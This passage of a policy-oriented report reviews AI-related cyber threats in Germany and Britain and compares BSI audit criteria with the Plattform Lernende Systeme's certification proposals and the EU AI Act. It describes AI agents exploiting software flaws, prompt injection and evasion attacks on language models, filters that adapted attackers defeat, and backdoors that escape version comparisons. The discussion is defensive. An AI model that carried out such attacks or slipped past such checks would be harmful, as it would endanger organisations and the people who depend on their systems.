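The BSI's newest annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), covers July 2025 to June 2026. The agency raised its assessment from "tense" to "tense to critical", partly because of AI. BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) reports 48 percent more attacks that exploit software flaws and 57 percent more scans for such flaws than in the previous period. AI agents now find flaws, write the code to exploit them and combine several flaws into one attack. The percentages cover all attacks and scans of these types, with or without AI, so they don't show how much of the increase AI caused.

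Defenders also have less time to repair flaws. Criminals now take only eight days on average to exploit a new one, according to the news agency dpa's *Lagebericht zu IT-Sicherheit* (2026). The email provider mailbox's *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the average for a year earlier as almost two months.

British reports changed within a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the NCSC warned on November 3 of a possible surge in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers were using software originally designed for simulated attacks, together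 with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Martin also reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, had warned in June that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence within months, not years.

The 2019 forecast about software flaws has proved the most accurate, including its warning about the days between a flaw's publication and its repair. The expectation that AI would mainly make attacks more efficient and easier to scale has also proved accurate. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) gives much the same outlook, in which attackers' goals stay largely unchanged while their speed and scale increase. Müller-Quade's group also advised looking beyond critical infrastructure to the networked devices that citizens and public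 authorities use. The BSI's score for vulnerable attack surfaces has since risen by 117 percent, mainly because of networked devices and AI.

Forged emails are still a plausible threat, but they are no longer the best single model of an attack. The BSI counted 20 percent fewer new malware variants spread by email, as attackers turned to systems they can reach directly from the internet. Spam filters do not protect those systems. The 20 percent figure is for new variants, so it does not show that fewer people received or opened harmful emails.

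The group's judgement about who could mount such attacks is now its most outdated. It expected the cost of AI to keep most attackers out for the time being, but cheap models have removed much of that barrier. The difference in access between attackers and defenders has also changed, since attackers now use tools built for defenders. A company can use similar tools to test its own systems, as Houdeau and Peissner suggest, but it still has to fix the flaws it finds.

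According to Martin, the NCSC's message is that established security practice still applies, but AI leaves less margin for error to organisations that neglect the basics. This supports the platform's ordinary advice more than its advice on AI tools. Houdeau and Peissner cover updates, secure logins and staff training in a single sentence of their nine recommendations. For a small firm, these measures should come first. A firm with an outdated server on the internet gains more from updating it than from installing a detector that reports the break-in. The BSI found that many organisations overestimate their resilience and are slow to adopt even basic measures.

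The 2019 paper explains that firms are slow to update because they test updates before installing them, wait for scheduled maintenance and lack staff. Some old industrial systems cannot take updates at all. Monthly maintenance is too late if attackers need eight days. If a machine cannot be updated, the firm can still disconnect it from the internet. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC now similarly wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours.

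That advice followed a new test result, in which two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK AI Security Institute. The exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published by NCSC on December 1, states that such progress changes the risk for every organisation. NCSC had given its reassuring message about established practice a week earlier, with a report on attacks that exploited only familiar weaknesses. If attackers get models that find unknown flaws on their own, prompt updates will protect a company less, because no update exists for a flaw the manufacturer hasn't discovered. The company would then depend on having few systems within attackers' reach and on noticing an intruder early.

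## Checking a system against BSI guidance

Once a company has chosen its protection, someone has to check whether it is adequate. Plattform Lernende Systeme can advise on this but does not carry out inspections. The BSI, a federal agency, writes criteria for auditors and also issues security certificates for conventional IT products.

There is little documented connection between Plattform Lernende Systeme and the BSI. Werner Schindler of the BSI co-wrote the platform's 2019 white paper with Müller-Quade and six others, and the paper cites the BSI's annual report for 2018. His co-authorship does not make the paper BSI guidance or show that the BSI later took its criteria from the platform. Where their advice matches, the more likely reason is that both rely on the same published research.

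The BSI says its Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2019, coordinates work on test criteria, methods and tools for auditors. The agency's AI publications range from auditable criteria to introductory reading.

### Criteria for cloud services

BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets minimum requirements for cloud services that use machine learning, from development to operation. It covers security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. Auditors normally apply it together with C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud services. For example, C5 requires a provider to manage risks systematically, and AIC4 also requires the provider to consider attacks specific to AI.

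Using the catalogue is voluntary. A provider shows compliance by hiring an auditor, who examines its processes and controls and documents the results in a report that customers can read; there is no certificate. According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the agency does not choose the auditors, take part in the audits or review the reports. BSI advises customers to request both the C5 and the AIC4 report at the start and then regularly, for instance once a year, and to study them closely. A provider with a report may still be unsuitable for a particular customer, who bears any remaining risk.

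Robustness is especially hard to audit, and the BSI considers it an open question how far it can be audited at all. AIC4 therefore relies heavily on disclosure. The provider must analyse what a lack of robustness could cause, take measures against it, and tell customers what form of robustness the service has and where its limits are. For example, if the provider of an image classifier reports tests against tiny changes to pixels, a customer who wants to use it to read road signs can see that the tests did not include stickers.

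The catalogue was written with methods such as deep neural networks in mind and does not explicitly focus on federated learning. The BSI says on its website that it will address this in a revision, but also that it has decided not to update the current version while international work on test criteria continues. An auditor who examines federated learning between hospitals, a method the platform recommends with reservations, therefore has to adapt the criteria on data management.

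### Guidance for developers and operators

Most of the BSI's other publications on AI offer advice without an associated audit. *AI security concerns in a nutshell* (2023) is an introduction for developers. *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) covers neural networks in more depth, including defences against each class of attack and best practices for verifying a network.

In November 2023 the BSI co-signed the international *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, led by the British and American cybersecurity agencies. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation, and place responsibility for security on providers rather than users. They include no audit procedure, so a company can show that it followed them only through its own records. Compliance with QUAIDAL, the BSI's 2025 catalogue on training data, is easier to check because the catalogue breaks data quality down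 into criteria, measures and metrics, and a developer can document the measurements for a particular data set.

A BSI paper by Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) describes the risks of language models for companies and authorities. The April 2024 version collects the countermeasures in one chapter and includes a table that matches them to the risks. A reviewer can start with a risk, look up its countermeasures and ask the operator which are in place.

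The agency's guide to evasion attacks on language models followed in November 2025. Paganini (2025) says in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* that it is meant for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities. The guide recommends technical filters, careful prompt design and organisational measures. It also offers design patterns for the system around the model, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026). A reviewer can easily confirm that a filter exists, but the broken defences described earlier show that it is much harder to confirm that the filter stops an attacker who has adapted to it. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* reports the BSI's warning that even leading AI providers struggle with these attacks.

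The BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published design principles for systems built on language models in August 2025. The principles apply zero trust, the rule that no user or component gets access merely because it is inside the system. Every request needs authorisation, the model's inputs and outputs are restricted, and risky components run in isolation. The two agencies advise against running such systems fully autonomously without human oversight. These principles also come without a certificate, but an auditor can check access rights by trying to exceed them.

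Two newer BSI catalogues cover AI systems in finance and in public authorities. d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* presents the finance catalogue as a way for financial institutions to test their AI systems systematically. According to usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, the finance catalogue turns the abstract requirements of the EU's AI Act into a practical testing framework, links questions about procedures to technical tests, and calls for regular audits. usd also reports that the catalogue for public authorities covers a system's whole life, including decommissioning. The platform's 2022 procedure has no specific measure for disposal, so an authority retiring a model should start with the BSI's catalogue.

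### Where the advice agrees and differs

| Point | Platform | BSI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack classes | Attacks on prediction, learning and privacy | Evasion, poisoning and backdoors, and privacy attacks |
| Training data | Documented selection, authorised access, independent checks | AIC4 criteria for data quality and access; metrics in the 2025 catalogue |
| Testing | Unusual inputs; regular comparison with the manufacturer's copy | Independent audit, with disclosure of robustness and its limits |
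| Fallback | A simpler mechanism that takes over | Reliability criteria in AIC4 |
| Human approval | Sign-off on what a system has learned and on changes to fixed rules | Human oversight of systems built on language models |
| Language models and agents | Company guidelines, approved tools, sensitive data kept outside the model | Filters, prompt design, restricted access, isolation |

The attack classes are nearly identical, but the terms can be misleading. The BSI's 2022 study uses "evasion attack" for what this report calls an adversarial input, and the guide to language models also uses it for prompt injection. A supplier who claims protection against evasion attacks should therefore specify which kind.

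For the platform, Beyerer and Müller-Quade suggest that a company and the system's manufacturer each run a copy of the system and compare the results on agreed test data at fixed intervals. If the copies disagree, someone may have manipulated one of them, or one may have learned something the other has not. But if the manufacturer delivered the system with a backdoor, both copies contain it and will agree. The comparison therefore helps detect changes made after delivery, but the buyer still needs another check before delivery.

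The BSI is generally more specific than the platform about what an auditor should examine. The platform's 2020 list of product certification criteria has only one question on IT security, whether the product is "secure". An auditor can't answer that without further criteria. The BSI's AIC4 provides some, but leaves the customer to judge how much robustness is enough. The BSI's advice also fits AI agents better. The principles it wrote with ANSSI give an auditor specific access rights to examine, whereas Houdeau and Peissner's company guidelines don't settle which tools an agent may use.

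The platform goes further where harm comes from people who are entitled to use the system. Beyerer and Müller-Quade propose works agreements to counter the monitoring of workers in the factory scenario. In these agreements, the company and its employees settle how the company may use the systems and their data. They also want employees to know which data about them exist, and for what purpose. An AIC4 audit would not reveal this misuse, because it does not determine whether a service processes personal data lawfully, so the manufacturer could buy a service that did well in the audit and still use it to rate every worker.

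Beyerer and Müller-Quade also want European rules on who is liable for an error or misuse, covering everyone from the developer to the person who repairs the system. They call for schools, chambers of commerce and adult education centres to teach people about misuse. AIC4 is a catalogue for information security, so such proposals are outside its scope.

### The platform's case for certification

*Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* ("Certification of AI systems", Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, 2020) sets out when an AI system should need a certificate. It defines certification as an independent third party's confirmation, usually for a limited time, that a system meets given standards. Neither a manufacturer's own declaration nor a check by the buyer counts as certification.

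Whether a system needs a certificate depends on what the authors call its criticality, which has two components. The first is the harm the system could do to life, the environment or people's rights, including how likely, lasting and controllable that harm is. Connections to other systems can spread the harm further. The second is how much choice people have. They have more if they can change the system's settings, switch to another product or avoid the system altogether.

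There is no formula for combining the two. A danger to life weighs heavily even if people can intervene. A robot vacuum cleaner can be harmless even when nobody is home to stop it, but it becomes more critical if it sends data about the household to its manufacturer. Heesen and colleagues therefore judge the system together with its use.

Their examples range from no certification to a possible ban. A spam filter needs no certificate. An algorithm that allocates university places should have one, and a state body should certify a credit-scoring system run by a company with great market power. Self-driving cars need formal approval that they meet legal requirements. The state might restrict or ban remote biometric identification. The authors leave the thresholds between these levels to regulators, further research and public debate, so a company with a new kind of product can't determine its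 obligations from these examples.

Examiners could certify the product, the process by which a company develops and runs it, or both. Heesen and colleagues recommend certifying the product, with or without the process. They suggest that the BSI and the test laboratories it recognises handle IT security, and that the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection organisations, handle functional safety. The IT security part follows an existing procedure for conventional IT products, in which a manufacturer applies to the BSI, a recognised laboratory examines the product and the BSI issues the certificate. AIC4, published a few months after their recommendation, gives the BSI no such role.

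In the 2022 paper, Beyerer and Müller-Quade extend the idea to systems already in use. They propose that policymakers require regular third-party checks for possible misuse, even after a system has been approved. The requirement would apply mainly to systems that could do serious harm and have very many users, for example in energy supply, transport and medicine. They acknowledge that Germany would first have to create or expand the bodies for these checks.

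### Cost, overregulation and systems that change

Start-ups and small firms find it hardest to pay for certification. Heesen and colleagues report that makers of conventional IT sometimes forgo improvements because recertification would be too expensive. They also warn that a competitor could switch to a technology that needs no certificate. They propose requiring certification only for critical uses and varying its depth. Documentation may be enough for a system with low criticality, while a more critical one needs independent tests. After an update, examiners could check only the changed component, such as a car's pedestrian detector.

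The last saving is uncertain, because a new component can affect the rest of the system. Heesen and colleagues acknowledge this and want examiners to consider the whole system too. Delay can also be dangerous when criminals exploit new flaws within days. A sensible rule would let manufacturers install urgent security updates first and have them examined afterwards.

Beyerer and Müller-Quade also concede that inspections are laborious and expensive, but they consider them indispensable for systems that could do great damage. This answers the objection about overregulation only if few systems fall into that category. Spam filters and most office software would be exempt. Inspecting a power grid's control system is easier to justify, because the people who would lose their electricity cannot choose another product.

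A harder objection is that a certificate describes a system on the day of the test, while a learning system may keep changing. Heesen and colleagues propose that examiners inspect the system periodically, as is done with cars. The intervals could grow longer if nothing irregular happened or if the manufacturer could prove that further learning would not make the system less safe. Examiners could also keep an old version and compare it with the current one, a method the paper calls "freeze".

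The comparison can reveal a change only on the inputs that examiners try. If someone has planted a backdoor since the last inspection, both versions may give the same answers until an input contains the trigger. Examiners therefore also need records of new training data and who approved it. Heesen and colleagues note that an advantage of certifying the process is that the certificate does not depend on later changes to the system. For the same reason, it cannot establish that the current model is safe.

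All this was difficult in 2020 because, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme, hardly any standards were specific enough to certify an AI system against. Examiners also lacked tools and expertise.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their lifecycle. The attacks it lists are data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and the exploitation of flaws in the model. For robustness, it mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which are similar to the technical fallback the platform recommended in 2019. Systems that keep learning must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data.

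The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date of these requirements for the uses it lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers should check the amended text for the date that applies to their kind of system.

Article 15 prescribes a result, while the platform's 2022 proposal covers who checks it and how often. Under the Act, providers assess many high-risk systems themselves, including safety components in energy supply. The platform wanted an outside body to check such systems. Medical devices, however, often need an outside examiner under the Act. Cars, trains and aircraft come under separate approval laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

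The rules on repeating assessments also differ. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but learning within limits that the provider set and documented in advance does not count as a substantial modification. Providers must monitor their systems in use, but the Act does not generally require an outside examiner to re-inspect every critical system periodically, as happens with cars. The platform's proposal would therefore still add to the law, and would be most useful for systems that learn in use, where the provider both sets and checks the limits.

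"Appropriate" is too vague for an auditor, and European standards are supposed to make it more precise. iTeh's *prEN 18282* describes a draft standard on AI cybersecurity that covers the attacks named in Article 15. The standard is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its purpose, which the platform's 2020 list lacked. Once such a standard is officially recognized under the Act, systems that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

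### Reporting an incident

Beyerer and Müller-Quade advised companies to report suspected espionage and sabotage to law enforcement, so that investigators could identify the attackers and other users could be warned. They referred to the IT security law at the time and the BSI's role under it.

Germany has since tightened its rules through the law that implements the EU's NIS 2 directive. Since 6 December 2025, many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services have had to report significant security incidents to the BSI. They must send a first report within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller one within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. The duty depends on the organisation and the damage, not on whether AI is involved. A covered hospital would have to report a poisoned model that seriously disrupted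 its services, but probably not a manipulated chatbot answer that a clerk noticed and deleted.

Other duties may apply to the same incident. If a prompt injection leaks customer files, data protection law generally gives the company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, to the market surveillance authority, usually within 15 days.

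A company can meet these deadlines only if it notices the incident and can reconstruct it, so reporting also requires the logs that the platform recommends. If the company buys an AI service, some of those logs are on the provider's computers. The contract should require the provider to send the necessary information within hours, because the company's first report may be due the next day.
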